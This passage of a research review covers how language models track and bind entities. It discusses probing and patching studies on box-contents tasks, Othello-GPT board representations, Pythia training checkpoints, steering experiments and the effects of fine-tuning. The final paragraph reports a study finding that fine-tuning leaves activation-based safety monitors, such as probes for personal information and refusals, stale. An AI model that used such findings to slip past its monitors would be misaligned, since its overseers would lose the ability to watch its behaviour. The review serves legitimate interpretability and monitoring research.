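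A probe can show that a hidden state contains the position of a clause. Finding the circuit can also show which attention heads supply that position, which heads use it, and what the model answers when researchers change the position. This is especially useful for comparing models of different sizes, because wider hidden states can inflate a probe's score but not a result based on the model's own answers.

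However, the most direct comparison, copying hidden states from one model into another, only works between closely related models. Llama 7B's hidden states have 4,096 entries and Llama 13B's have 5,120, so researchers can't copy one into the other. A given head in the 7B model also has no obvious counterpart in the 13B. To compare models of different sizes, researchers have to check whether they go through the same steps, which is a looser standard than whether they use the same heads.

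Even between related models, shared heads are weaker evidence than they seem. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's parameters, so its heads tend to keep their roles unless training favours different ones. A head can also stay important while doing something different, so its function needs a separate test. The circuits are also incomplete. After the researchers disabled all 68 Value Fetchers they had found in FLoat, the full model was still right 51% of the time, so other heads must be able to perform the same function.

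The comparison of fine-tuned models uses four models of one size and one simple kind of list. Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B would be a better pair for studying specialisation in code, because they have the same width, start from the same parameters and differ in how well they track boxes whose contents have changed. Cross-model patching could test which heads are responsible for the improvement in tracking these changes.

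## Whether pretrained models update a state or collect the facts when asked

If a box's contents haven't changed, a model can answer a question about them by looking up their original description. Once sentences have added and removed things, the model must either keep an up-to-date record of the contents or combine those sentences when asked. Tang and colleagues used texts that applied all three operations to boxes to test which method pretrained models use without fine-tuning for the task.

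The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and most of the detailed results are for Code Llama 13B. The models continued the text without instructions or worked examples, and they did badly. When empty boxes are excluded, Code Llama 13B listed exactly the right contents 12.6% of the time after one operation on the box and 28.5% after two. With empty boxes included, Llama 3.1 70B was right 28.8% of the time after one operation and 56.3% after two. Two worked examples raised its score after one operation to 91.3%.

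In many of the errors, the model failed to write that an empty box contained "nothing", so the researchers left empty boxes out of most experiments. When they traced mechanisms, they used only texts where the first object the model named was correct. Those results describe how a model finds one object in the box, which is easier than listing all of them.

### Reading every box, or only one

Tang and colleagues fitted their three sets of probes at the final "the" of the question. For each object, the global probes predict which box holds it, the local probes predict whether it is in the box the question asks about, and the mention probes predict whether the text has named it.

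In Code Llama 13B, the global probes were right for fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects, where chance is about 12%. The local probes reached nearly 90%, where chance is about 50%, and the mention probes also did well. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

Even the small success of the global probes may not reflect any information about the other boxes. If the hidden state held only the number and contents of the queried box, the probes could correctly place the objects in that box, which are about one in seven. Guessing the rest with 12% accuracy would bring the total to about 25%.

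The model might still have kept a running record at earlier tokens without copying it to the end. To check, the researchers also probed the box-number token in each operation, where an updated record of that box should be readable.

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B, box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Code Llama 13B, box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
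| Code Llama 13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |

Precision is much more informative than accuracy here because most mentioned objects are in some other box. When the probe at an operation predicted that an object was in the box, it was wrong more than 80% of the time. At the final "the", such predictions were right more than half the time, so the model seems to determine the contents of the queried box only at that token.

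The probes at the operations have a serious weakness, though. Tang and colleagues trained them only on the last layer, because the probes at the final "the" had worked best near the end of the model. But later tokens can't attend to the last layer's output, which is used only to predict the next word. A running record that later tokens could use would have to be in earlier layers, and a probe might no longer be able to read it from the last one.

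Another of their checks partly fills this gap. They trained probes at the box numbers, not only in the last layer, to report whether each object mentioned so far had never been in each box, was there now, or had been removed. These probes did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Similar probes for only the object and box in the current sentence did well. So the model represents the change described in the current sentence, but there is no sign that it adds this to a growing record.

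### Earlier contents of the same box

A model could also process the box's history layer by layer, starting only after the question appears. The box's earlier contents should then be easiest to decode from earlier layers.

Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for the queried box's final contents and for its contents before each operation on it, then tested the probes on texts that the model had answered correctly. The probes for earlier contents did somewhat worse than those for the final contents, but all did best at around the same layers. This held for different numbers of operations and for both Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B.

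The researchers conclude that the models collect the relevant facts from the text in parallel once the question names a box, rather than updating a state from sentence to sentence or from layer to layer. The evidence against a full record at the final token is strong, but the case against layer-by-layer updating is weaker, because a model that handled two operations in neighbouring layers would produce peaks too close together to tell apart.

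Models trained only on permutations instead combine operations in a tree. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the boxes text names the objects each operation affects, so the model has little need to keep a record. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues more generally that transformers can often turn state tracking into retrieval because they can re-examine their whole input.

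### Putting an object in

Retrieval must still account for operations, because copying every object mentioned with Box 2 would include objects that are no longer in it. Tang and colleagues therefore studied each operation separately.

For "put", they used texts in which the queried box held two objects, one from the opening sentence and one added by a later sentence. They used path patching to trace the attention heads responsible for each object and found the same four steps as in the circuit for unchanged boxes: some heads read the clause, others detect its position, others pass the position on, and others fetch the object. In Code Llama 13B, the circuit had 106 heads for the original object and 118 for the added one.

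The two circuits shared many of the heads that pass on the position and fetch the object, but few of those that do the earlier steps. Different heads can do the same job, so the researchers also swapped one group of heads at a time between the circuits. The clause-reading heads were the most interchangeable, although the circuits had few of them in common. The directions in the hidden state that carried the original object's position also worked equally well for the added object.

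So the model treats "put" as one more binding. It finds the added object much as it finds an object from the opening sentence, and nothing in the circuit rewrites an earlier record of the box. Gemma 2 2B gave similar results, except that its position-detecting heads were less interchangeable.

Code Llama's full answers fit this account. On these texts, the first object it named was correct 91% of the time, but it gave the complete contents only 19% of the time. It usually listed either the original contents or the added objects, rarely both. Storing the two separately and having trouble collecting both would explain this, though the model might simply tend to stop too early.

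### Taking an object out

After reading "remove the jar from Box 2", a model has to avoid answering "jar", which its binding circuit would otherwise find. Tang and colleagues first compared the model's scores for possible next words with and without such a sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, probably by making it clearer that the next word should be an object. The removed object gained the least, so it dropped in the ranking.

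It also dropped, though by less, when the jar was removed from a box other than the one asked about. The model seemed to suppress the jar for every box instead of taking it out of Box 2. The normal boxes task can't reveal this because each object exists only once, so a removed object is never the right answer for any box.

To find out where the model stores this information, the researchers trained 700 probes, one for each pair of an object and a box, to predict whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been removed. The probes detected the removal at both "jar" and "2", most clearly at around layers 5 to 10, and were more accurate at the box number. Taken alone, the probe results suggest that the model uses a tag marking the jar as removed from Box 2.

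The researchers then took texts on which the model had answered correctly and erased the tag from the hidden state, one token and one layer at a time, by deleting the directions that the probe reads.

Erasing the tag at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again, while it still named the other objects in the box. Erasing the tag at "2" did not bring the jar back, even in many layers at once, and neither did pushing the hidden state at "2" towards "there". So although the removal can be read at both tokens, only the copy at the object affects the answer. The same experiment on Llama 3.1 70B gave the same result.

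Word order helps explain why the tag applies to the whole text. In these sentences the object always comes before the box number, so the hidden state at "jar" can't yet contain that number. The model could look up where the jar was earlier, but the simplest thing to record at that point is that a jar is being removed. Changing the wording to "from Box 2, remove the jar" would test whether the tag then becomes specific to the box.

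It is still unclear how the model uses the tag when it answers. The researchers looked for a circuit like the one for "put", in which the removal sentence would pass on the position of the object to suppress. Patching the whole sentence gave the predicted answer only about 15% of the time.

A "move" combines the other two operations. The model puts a removal tag on the moved object and an arrival tag on the new box's number. Erasing the removal tag brought the object back to the old box, and erasing the arrival tag made it disappear from the new one. A removal tag that applied everywhere should also suppress the object in its new box. The arrival tag presumably outweighs it, but these experiments don't show how.

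### Failures that follow from a global tag

If the tag really suppresses an object everywhere, the model should fail in situations that the normal task leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations:

- **Removing an absent object.** The hat is in Box 3, and a sentence removes the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Duplicate objects.** Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and a sentence removes the pill from Box 0. The pill in Box 3 should remain.
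- **Putting an object back.** A sentence removes the peach from Box 1, and the next one puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object and how often erasing the tag at the best layer fixed the failure.

| Situation | Code Llama 13B: left out | Repaired | Llama 3.1 70B: left out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
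| Duplicate objects | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Object put back | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

These failures are good evidence for the account, since Tang and colleagues predicted them from the model's internals. Erasing the tag also made Code Llama list most of the missing pills and hats, so the tag must have caused most of those omissions. The failure rates alone would be less convincing, because Code Llama often gives incomplete lists and might have left out the pill even if nothing had been removed.

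It caused fewer of the failures with objects put back, where the repair worked only 24% of the time in the 13B model. The researchers think the model also needs to get the order of the two sentences right, which erasing a tag can't help with. (For the 70B model, the 0.50 means almost nothing, because a failure rate of 0.01 leaves only a handful of texts to repair.)

The absent-object texts are a bit unfair as a test of tracking because, unlike the other two situations, they have no clear right answer. A sentence that removes the hat from a box that has no hat looks like a mistake, and a reader might reasonably assume the writer meant the hat in Box 3.

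### Is this a difference of size?

Llama 3.1 70B made fewer of these errors than Code Llama 13B in every situation and almost never lost an object that had been put back. This comparison can't show that larger models switch to a better strategy, because the two models differ in specialisation and generation as well as size. Code Llama 13B is a code-specialised model built on Llama 2, from 2023, while Llama 3.1 70B is a newer, general model with different training data.

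The internal results also don't suggest that the 70B model uses a new strategy. In both models, the global probes failed, the probes for earlier contents had no separate peaks, and the removal tag that mattered was at the object. The 70B model's probes had higher recall at the operations (51% compared with 29%), but this is weak evidence that the model was starting to keep a running record, because precision was about equally low in both models and the 70B model's probes used wider hidden states.

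A model could also get the returned peach right without keeping a running record. When asked, it could collect both the removal and the later "put" and give priority to the more recent one. Most likely, both models retrieve facts when asked and the 70B model is better at combining them. Tang and colleagues also found hints of a removal mechanism specific to the box, but it was too weak to override the global one. The box-specific mechanism could be stronger in Llama 3.1 70B, which would explain the model's lower failure rate with duplicates.

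The evidence about code is slightly better. The researchers repeated the ranking comparison on other models and also found the global suppression in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They list both as models without code pretraining, although a small part of Llama 2's data was code. Code Llama 13B, which is Llama 2 13B trained on 500 billion more tokens of mostly code, shows the same suppression. It therefore probably inherited the effect from Llama 2, and the further training didn't remove it.

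Only Llama 2 7B showed no significant suppression of objects removed from other boxes. It might handle removals differently from the 13B model, or hardly handle them at all. The ranking comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, but the second is quite plausible because the 7B model scored very poorly on changed boxes.

Running the three failure tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B would separate the effects of model size and generation much better, and running them on Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B would similarly isolate the effect of code training. The prompts would also need care, because those that make these models most accurate may change how some of them do the task. In Code Llama 13B, removing an object from one box affected nearby boxes more than distant ones when the prompt had no examples, but two worked examples mostly eliminated this pattern. The pattern remained in Gemma 2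 9B.

### Patching a swap instead of probing it

Most of the evidence against a running record is that linear probes failed to find one, but a model could store the state in a form these probes can't read, perhaps spread over several tokens. Liu's decoder, which combines hidden states from many sentences, recovered 97.3% of object locations even when it used only the text up to each point, but the decoder was evidently doing the updating itself.

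Patching avoids this problem because it tests whether replacing a hidden state changes the model's own answer, whatever form the information takes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) applies patching to instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. In its texts, three boxes each hold an object, a sentence swaps the contents of two boxes, and a question follows.

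Suppose Box R holds a rabbit and Box S holds a sock, and then their contents are swapped. A model that updates its record would store the sock in R and the rabbit in S as soon as it has read the swap. Another model could keep the original bindings and, when asked about Box R, use the swap to look up Box S instead.

The researchers took a hidden state from a text with a different correct answer and patched it in at either the full stop after the swap or the colon where the model has to answer. If the model had already stored the updated contents of the boxes at the full stop, patching there should change the answers about all three. It had a limited effect, and only on the box in question. Patching at the colon had a stronger effect and worked for every box.

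Information about the sock also went almost directly from its first mention to the answer without passing through the swap sentence, while information about the boxes did pass through it. This fits a redirected lookup much better than an updated record.

They then found a small circuit of 38 attention heads, out of 672 in Gemma 2 9B, that was enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads acts as a pointer to the answer's place in the text. When the researchers gave these heads the attention pattern from another text, where the answer was in a different place, the model shifted towards the object in that place in the original text, and hardly at all towards the object named in the other text.

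An attention head compares a query at the current token with a key at each earlier token. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the binding identifier in the pointer heads' queries redirected their strongest attention in 47% of cases, and changing it in the keys did so in 31%. As expected if the heads match identifiers, changing both so that they matched again redirected it in only 12%, close to the 6% from a random change.

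In the two Llama models, changing the keys had a clear effect but changing the queries had almost none, and changing both didn't cancel the effect. So the models seem to use the same general method but differ in the internal details. Those details varied more by model family than by size. Llama 3.2 3B was partly an exception, because its pointer heads had a less distinct role, but it was also the only model of the four that often got the task wrong.

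These results support Tang and colleagues' finding but weaken their explanation for it. A sentence that swaps the contents of Box R and Box S doesn't name the rabbit or the sock, so a model can't read an object's new location directly from it. Yet the models still worked out locations only when asked. Naming the objects may make a running record less useful, but it can't be the only reason the models don't keep one.

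A single swap is an easy test, though, because the model only has to redirect its lookup once. Oh and Demberg added more boxes and a distracting second swap, with similar results, but they didn't study long series in which each swap depends on the ones before. In such a series, a model that redirects its lookup would have to follow the object back through several swaps after the question arrives, and each step would need the result of another. That may be why Llama 3 8B and 70B did no better than guessing after five swaps on HandSwap, although nobody has traced the circuit in that task.

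Their largest model has 12 billion parameters, so the support at 70 billion still comes only from Tang and colleagues. The lookback study tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that the largest also fetched the relevant facts after the question, but no objects moved in its stories.

### Board games, where models do hold the full state

Some transformers represent a complete and current world state at every token. The best-known is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue games of Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The model has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Its training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares. After training, the moves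 it predicted were legal 99.99% of the time.

Linear probes at first did poorly at reading the board from this model because they used the wrong labels, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Before that, the poor results had looked like a warning against trusting linear probes, since small neural networks could read the board.

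| Probe on Othello-GPT | Labels for each square | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |
| Always the most likely label for that square and move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |

The model stores whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a probe must combine these labels with whose turn it is to recover the colours. This requires a small network rather than a linear probe.

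The model also uses this record to predict moves. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the hidden states along the probe's directions to change the owner of a disc, the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. Karvonen (2024) extended the approach in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, using linear probes to read the board from a model trained on real chess games.

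The boxes probes could have failed for the same reason as the early Othello probes, perhaps because the model stores the contents of all the boxes under a scheme that nobody has tried. A nonlinear probe would be an obvious next test, with controls for how much of the tracking the probe does itself. The patching results make a hidden record less likely, at least after a single swap, because patching doesn't depend on choosing the right labels.

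Differences in training also give good reason to expect the two kinds of model to differ. Legal moves in Othello depend on discs all over the board, so training requires the model to use the whole state after every move. In the boxes text, the word after "Remove the apple from Box 2" is likely to be "Put", "Move" or "Remove" whatever the boxes contain, so working out the contents of all seven boxes at that point would barely improve the prediction. Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining does little to encourage models to learn information irrelevant to the task at hand.

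Size clearly doesn't explain the difference, since a small model can hold a full state if its training requires one, and a far larger model trained without that requirement may not. Othello-GPT has less than a thousandth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, although they grew stronger with depth.

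But even Othello-GPT can't be updating its board one move at a time, since a game has up to 60 moves and the model has only 8 layers. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that it estimates the board from many local rules, each usually but not always right. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. So a model can represent the current state at every token, as Othello-GPT does, without updating it incrementally.

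Ordinary stories probably fall between Othello and the boxes task. What a character does next often depends on where things are, so tracking locations can help a model predict the next sentence, but only for the things likely to matter. Drożdż and Heilbron note that their tests can't show which method models use on stories, and that it is still unknown whether the mechanisms found in the boxes task also operate there.

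## Probes followed through pretraining and later code training

A difference between two finished models has many possible causes. Pythia 1B differs from Pythia 410M in both depth and width, and Code Llama 13B differs from Llama 2 13B by 500 billion tokens of mixed training. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training, leaves fewer possible causes. The checkpoints have the same depth and width, so the probes fitted to them have the same number of parameters. If a probe does better on the later checkpoint, the extra training is the likely reason. Pythia is especially useful because researchers can compare a small and a large model after identical training.

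Comparing checkpoints doesn't show which part of the training mattered, though. A model gets better at almost everything during pretraining, so a probe's score could rise because the model reads the text better or because it stores the text's facts better.

### Lists of bindings in Pythia

Ravulapalli and Chadha followed probes through training in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Each of their texts lists several things with a task for each, such as "lamp: paint", followed by a block of distracting tokens and a prompt such as "The task for lamp is:". The pairs are new in every text, so a model can't know the answer from its training data. The pairs don't change after they are listed, so this tests binding rather than tracking.

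The tasks come from a pool of 25 words, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. A probe that could tell which tasks are on a list of K pairs, but not which thing each task belongs to, would be right 1/K of the time, or 16.7% for six pairs. The researchers use this stricter 1/K baseline.

They fitted probes to the hidden state at the question's last token, in a fixed middle layer, at 7 to 14 checkpoints per model. They left out Pythia 2.8B because some of its public checkpoints contained identical weights. At 1.4B, the probe's accuracy rose from each checkpoint to the next, and at 1B and 6.9B it rose almost as consistently. At 160M and 410M, it showed no significant trend and stayed near the baseline. The three larger models reached final accuracies between 0.65 and 0.71.

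Nearly all of the difference in readability lies between the 410M and 1B models, which looks more like a threshold than a steady increase with size. A steady increase would have put the 6.9B model well ahead of the 1B. However, this evidence comes from only five sizes, two below the gap and three above it, and a steep but gradual rise that levels off by 1B would produce the same results.

An earlier study of finished models, *Legible Failures*, fits a threshold less well. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used lists of eight pairs followed by 64 random tokens, and chose the probe's layer on separate texts. They also kept each list fixed while asking about all eight things in turn, so a probe that detects only which tasks are present, or which came last, gives the same answer every time and scores 1/8 (0.125).

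| Pythia size | Layers | Model's own accuracy | Probe, asked about each thing in turn | Probe, on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 24 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.077 |
| 1B | 16 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 0.235 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.259 | 0.714 | 0.639 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.374 | 0.662 | 0.529 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.230 | 0.379 | 0.337 |

Here the 1B model is closer to the 410M than to the 1.4B, and the 6.9B loses most of the earlier gain. Overfitting could explain some of that loss, since the researchers fitted a 25-class probe on only 400 texts, and the 6.9B model's hidden states are twice as wide as the 1.4B's. But the 6.9B model's own answers were also worse than the 2.8B's, so overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers, so the difference between them can't come from depth, though it might come from width.

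Bigger models aren't ahead in the OLMo 2 family either. At the last checkpoints tested, the probe scored 2.33 times the baseline on the 1B model and 1.58 times on the 13B model. The code for these results isn't public, so outsiders can't check how the researchers chose the layers.

A different measure of the models' answers gives a smoother picture. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a list can have before accuracy falls halfway from its level for a single pair to chance. For 11 models of up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as

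capacity ∝ N^0.82

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters raises capacity by about 77%, with no jump at any particular size. But on a coarser version of the measure, Pythia went only from 3 pairs at 410M to 4 at 12B, while Qwen2.5 3B reached the test's maximum of 24. How developers trained a model can evidently matter more than a large difference in size. A transformer with just 5 million parameters could also learn lists of three or four pairs when the researchers trained it on nothing else, so a small model isn't inherently unable to bind.

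### Why Pythia 410M fails on lists and succeeds on stories

The probe's failure at 410M seems to conflict with the result of Drożdż and Heilbron, in whose story test the same model did as well as human readers. But the model also fails to answer the list questions. In the earlier study it was right 10.9% of the time, slightly below what guessing among the listed tasks would achieve, so there is less reason to suspect that it stores bindings in a form the probe can't read. The conflict is therefore between two tasks, which differ in several ways that could explain it.

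The lists are longer, with six or eight pairs, whereas a story has at most four objects. Pythia 410M recalls a single pair at least 91.8% of the time, but with three pairs its accuracy falls more than halfway to chance.

The distracting tokens probably matter even more. Adding a block of 256 of them reduced the 410M model's accuracy on a single pair by more than half, the largest loss among the 12 models that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this way. In the stories, only an ordinary sentence such as "She took a sip of water" separates the events from the test.

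Scoring is also much more lenient for the stories, where the right continuation has to beat only one alternative, than for the lists, where the right task has to beat 24. When the Pythia models had to write an object's location themselves, they scored at or below chance.

Some of the story pairs don't require binding. In one of the simplest, Dora puts a photo into a bag. The right continuation has her take it out of the bag, and the wrong one has her take it out of a drawer, which the story never mentioned. A model could pass just by preferring a word it has already seen. That preference can't explain all the results, because many of the harder stories mention both places beforehand.

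Most likely, Pythia 410M can bind a few things over a short stretch of normal text, but the lists require more than that. Giving it two-pair lists without distractors and scoring its choice between two continuations would test this. Fitting probes to its hidden states on the stories would show whether the bindings can also be read from those states.

### Whether reading comes before use

Researchers can compare a series of checkpoints to test whether information becomes readable in a model's hidden states before the model can act on it. For some kinds of knowledge, it clearly does. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that in OLMo 2 7B, the geometric arrangement of numbers, months and hours in the hidden states reached half of its final strength within 21 billion training tokens. The ability to step through them, as in "three months after March", reached its halfway point only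 after 84 billion or 630 billion tokens, depending on the kind of item.

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for the same order in small transformers (405,000 to 151 million parameters) trained on eight algorithmic tasks such as sorting and addition. Billa counted a model as able to do a task if its accuracy stayed at 50% or above for three checkpoints. For five of the six model sizes, Billa fitted probes at the last checkpoint before the model could do each task. In the 85-million-parameter model, the probe was right 84% of the time on two-digit addition, compared with 48% for the model itself. On reversing five digits, the probe scored 77% and the model 0%.

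Those gaps are smaller than they look, because the probe is scored on each token and the model on the entire answer. A probe that got each digit right 77% of the time, independently, would reverse all five correctly only about 27% of the time. Billa also notes that probes can compare two numbers well even when the network's parameters are random. The experiments support the idea that information becomes readable before the model can answer correctly, but they don't show how long before.

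Billa measured how many dimensions Pythia's hidden states effectively use. This number collapses early in training and then partly recovers. In Pythia 2.8B, it had recovered by step 1,000 on a set of logic puzzles, which the model couldn't solve at all until after step 10,000. But the collapse happened at about the same time for every benchmark, so it would precede anything a model learns late, and its timing is not evidence that the puzzle answers could be read from the hidden states early.

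For bindings, the probe ended up far more accurate than the model's own answers, but it did not clearly start improving first. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* includes a second implementation, with separate analysis code, run on every public checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's own answers reached only 0.610. There was no significant difference in when the two started to improve. However, the probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so it may have started improving before then.

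Such a gap can persist in a finished model. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between representations that are *deployable* for a task, which play a causal role in the response, and those that are *inert*, which are present but play no such role. They put an unrelated word at each position on a grid and gave models a long random walk across it. As the walk went on, the hidden states of neighbouring words moved closer together and came to reflect the grid's layout.

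The models then saw examples of a simple rule, such as "move two places down", and had to apply it to a new word. Three Gemma 3 models, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B got about 40% right at best on a four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' hidden states also reflected the grid less well in the rule examples than in the walk. The models represented the layout while reading the walk but mostly failed to use it in the later task.

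The same caution applies to probes on world states. Even if a probe can find a box's contents while the model is reading, the model may not be able to use them when answering a question.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

*Steering* is a way to test whether a readable binding can at least influence the output. Suppose the model answers "carry" and the probe, reading the same hidden state, picks "paint". The researchers push the hidden state h from the first answer towards the second and let the remaining layers finish:

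h′ = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ u

Here u is a unit vector pointing from "carry" to "paint", and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The method never uses the right answer, and it does nothing when the model and the probe agree.

In Pythia 1.4B, steering corrected 1.9% of the model's errors early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end. In the 6.9B model, the share rose from 15.8% to 51.1%. Steering can also ruin a correct answer when the probe is wrong, so its net effect on all texts matters too. At step 8,000, steering slightly lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the final checkpoint, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

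Repairs could have increased either because the probe got better at picking the right answer or because the model became more responsive to steering. To partly separate these explanations, the researchers also steered the model towards the true answer. The table gives the percentage of errors corrected by steering towards each answer. These figures come from saved runs, whose rates for the probe's answer differ slightly from those above.

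| Model and step | Towards the true answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, step 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.4B, step 8,000 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| 1.4B, step 143,000 | 89 | 64 | 8 |
| 6.9B, step 1,000 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| 6.9B, step 8,000 | 46 | 16 | 3 |
| 6.9B, step 143,000 | 87 | 55 | 8 |

By step 8,000, the 1.4B model already responded to the right push almost as well as it ever would, so most of the later increase in repairs probably came from a better probe target. In the 6.9B model, both the response and the probe target seem to have improved. The saved totals don't show how often the probe's target was right in each case, so the researchers couldn't measure the two contributions exactly.

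These results don't prove that the unmodified model uses the direction. The added vector is half as long as the hidden state, and a change that large may affect later layers even if the direction normally doesn't. Part of the direction may also represent the word "paint", in which case steering inserts an answer without fixing the faulty lookup. As a check on their code, Ravulapalli and colleagues ran an extreme version of this by pushing the last layer's output directly towards the right word. This corrected 99 to 100% of errors, whatever their cause. A better test of whether the model uses the direction would be to delete it when the model is right and see whether the model starts to fail.

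Other steering results are much less encouraging. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia sizes from 160M to 12B, omitting the 1.4B, at eight checkpoints each and on four kinds of task. Probes could decode the target almost perfectly from step 1,000 at every size. But steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, and it did harm in four early ones.

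The two sets of results may not conflict, because the tasks differ and Xun's main measurements use a push of length one, which is almost certainly far smaller than half the length of a hidden state. If a probe can read a target nearly perfectly from a 160M model that has barely started training, the target may be easy to read from the wording of the prompt, and there may be little for the model to use. Either way, a high probe score didn't predict whether steering would work.

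### What the model's own scores already contain

At the final checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B, the probe was right in 225 of the 272 cases where the model was wrong. This comparison uses only the model's top answer and ignores its scores for the other candidates, so it does not establish that the model encodes the binding and then loses it on the way to the output.

A simple example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* shows why that matters. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. A always has the higher score, so the model always answers A and is wrong whenever B is right. The correct answer can still be read from B's score, but choosing the higher score ignores that information.

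The researchers therefore trained one decoder on the last layer's hidden states and another on the model's scores for the 25 candidate tasks. They compared the two by log loss, which penalises a decoder for giving the right answer a low probability. On the examples the final checkpoint got wrong, the score decoder's loss was 0.007 lower, with an interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher than the hidden-state decoder's. So they found no sign that the hidden states held information about the binding that the scores lacked.

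But this is a weak test because neither decoder worked well. On those errors, the decoder trained on hidden states was right 14.0% of the time and the one trained on scores 18.1%. Guessing at random among the six listed tasks would give 16.7%. Both decoders had only 20 training examples per class and were tested on a wording they hadn't been trained on. The probes behind the steering results read an earlier layer, where the binding was easier to find. The comparison weakens the claim that the final step discards the binding, but it can't rule that out.

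### Fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on code

Further training can change a model's answers and a probe's accuracy by different amounts. OLMo 2 7B has public checkpoints from the base model and from three later stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. During supervised fine-tuning, the model's errors fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 texts, and the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. The two later stages changed both very little.

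Fine-tuning may have taught the model to gather the answer at the end of a question, where the probe reads, rather than created new bindings. The capacity measurements suggest this, since accuracy crossed the halfway mark at 16 pairs in the base model and after every later stage. But that measure is coarse and could have missed a moderate improvement.

The checkpoints from code training come from a version of Olmo 3 7B that the Allen Institute for AI trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Over 2,400 steps, its accuracy on lists of ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%. With 300 texts per checkpoint, that drop is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Still, there is no sign that the coding training improved the model's binding.

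During this training, the score of a *frozen* probe, fitted once on the base model, fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a *refitted* probe, trained again at each checkpoint, fell only to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's drop therefore reflects a mismatch between the old probe and the changed model. The rest could be a loss of readable information, but another set of refitted probes on the same training run showed no clear trend.

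Code Llama 13B is Llama 2 13B with further training on code. Their hidden states have the same width, so a probe for box contents fitted on the general model will run on the code model without an error. If its score drops, the code model may have stopped representing the contents, or it may represent them along a different direction. Only refitting the probe on the code model can distinguish these cases. If the original probe keeps its score without refitting, that shows the direction survived the training.

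Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found the same pattern with probes for safety-related properties, such as whether a prompt contains personal information. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, storing the parameters at lower precision seriously weakened only about 2% of the frozen probes, while fine-tuning with small added sets of parameters weakened 43%. Refitting the probes recovered most of the loss. Across all the updates, probes for personal information went stale 57% of the time and probes for refusals only 8%, so one probe's survival is weak evidence for another's. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion extra tokens, a far bigger change than this kind of fine-tuning, so frozen probes would probably do worse there.

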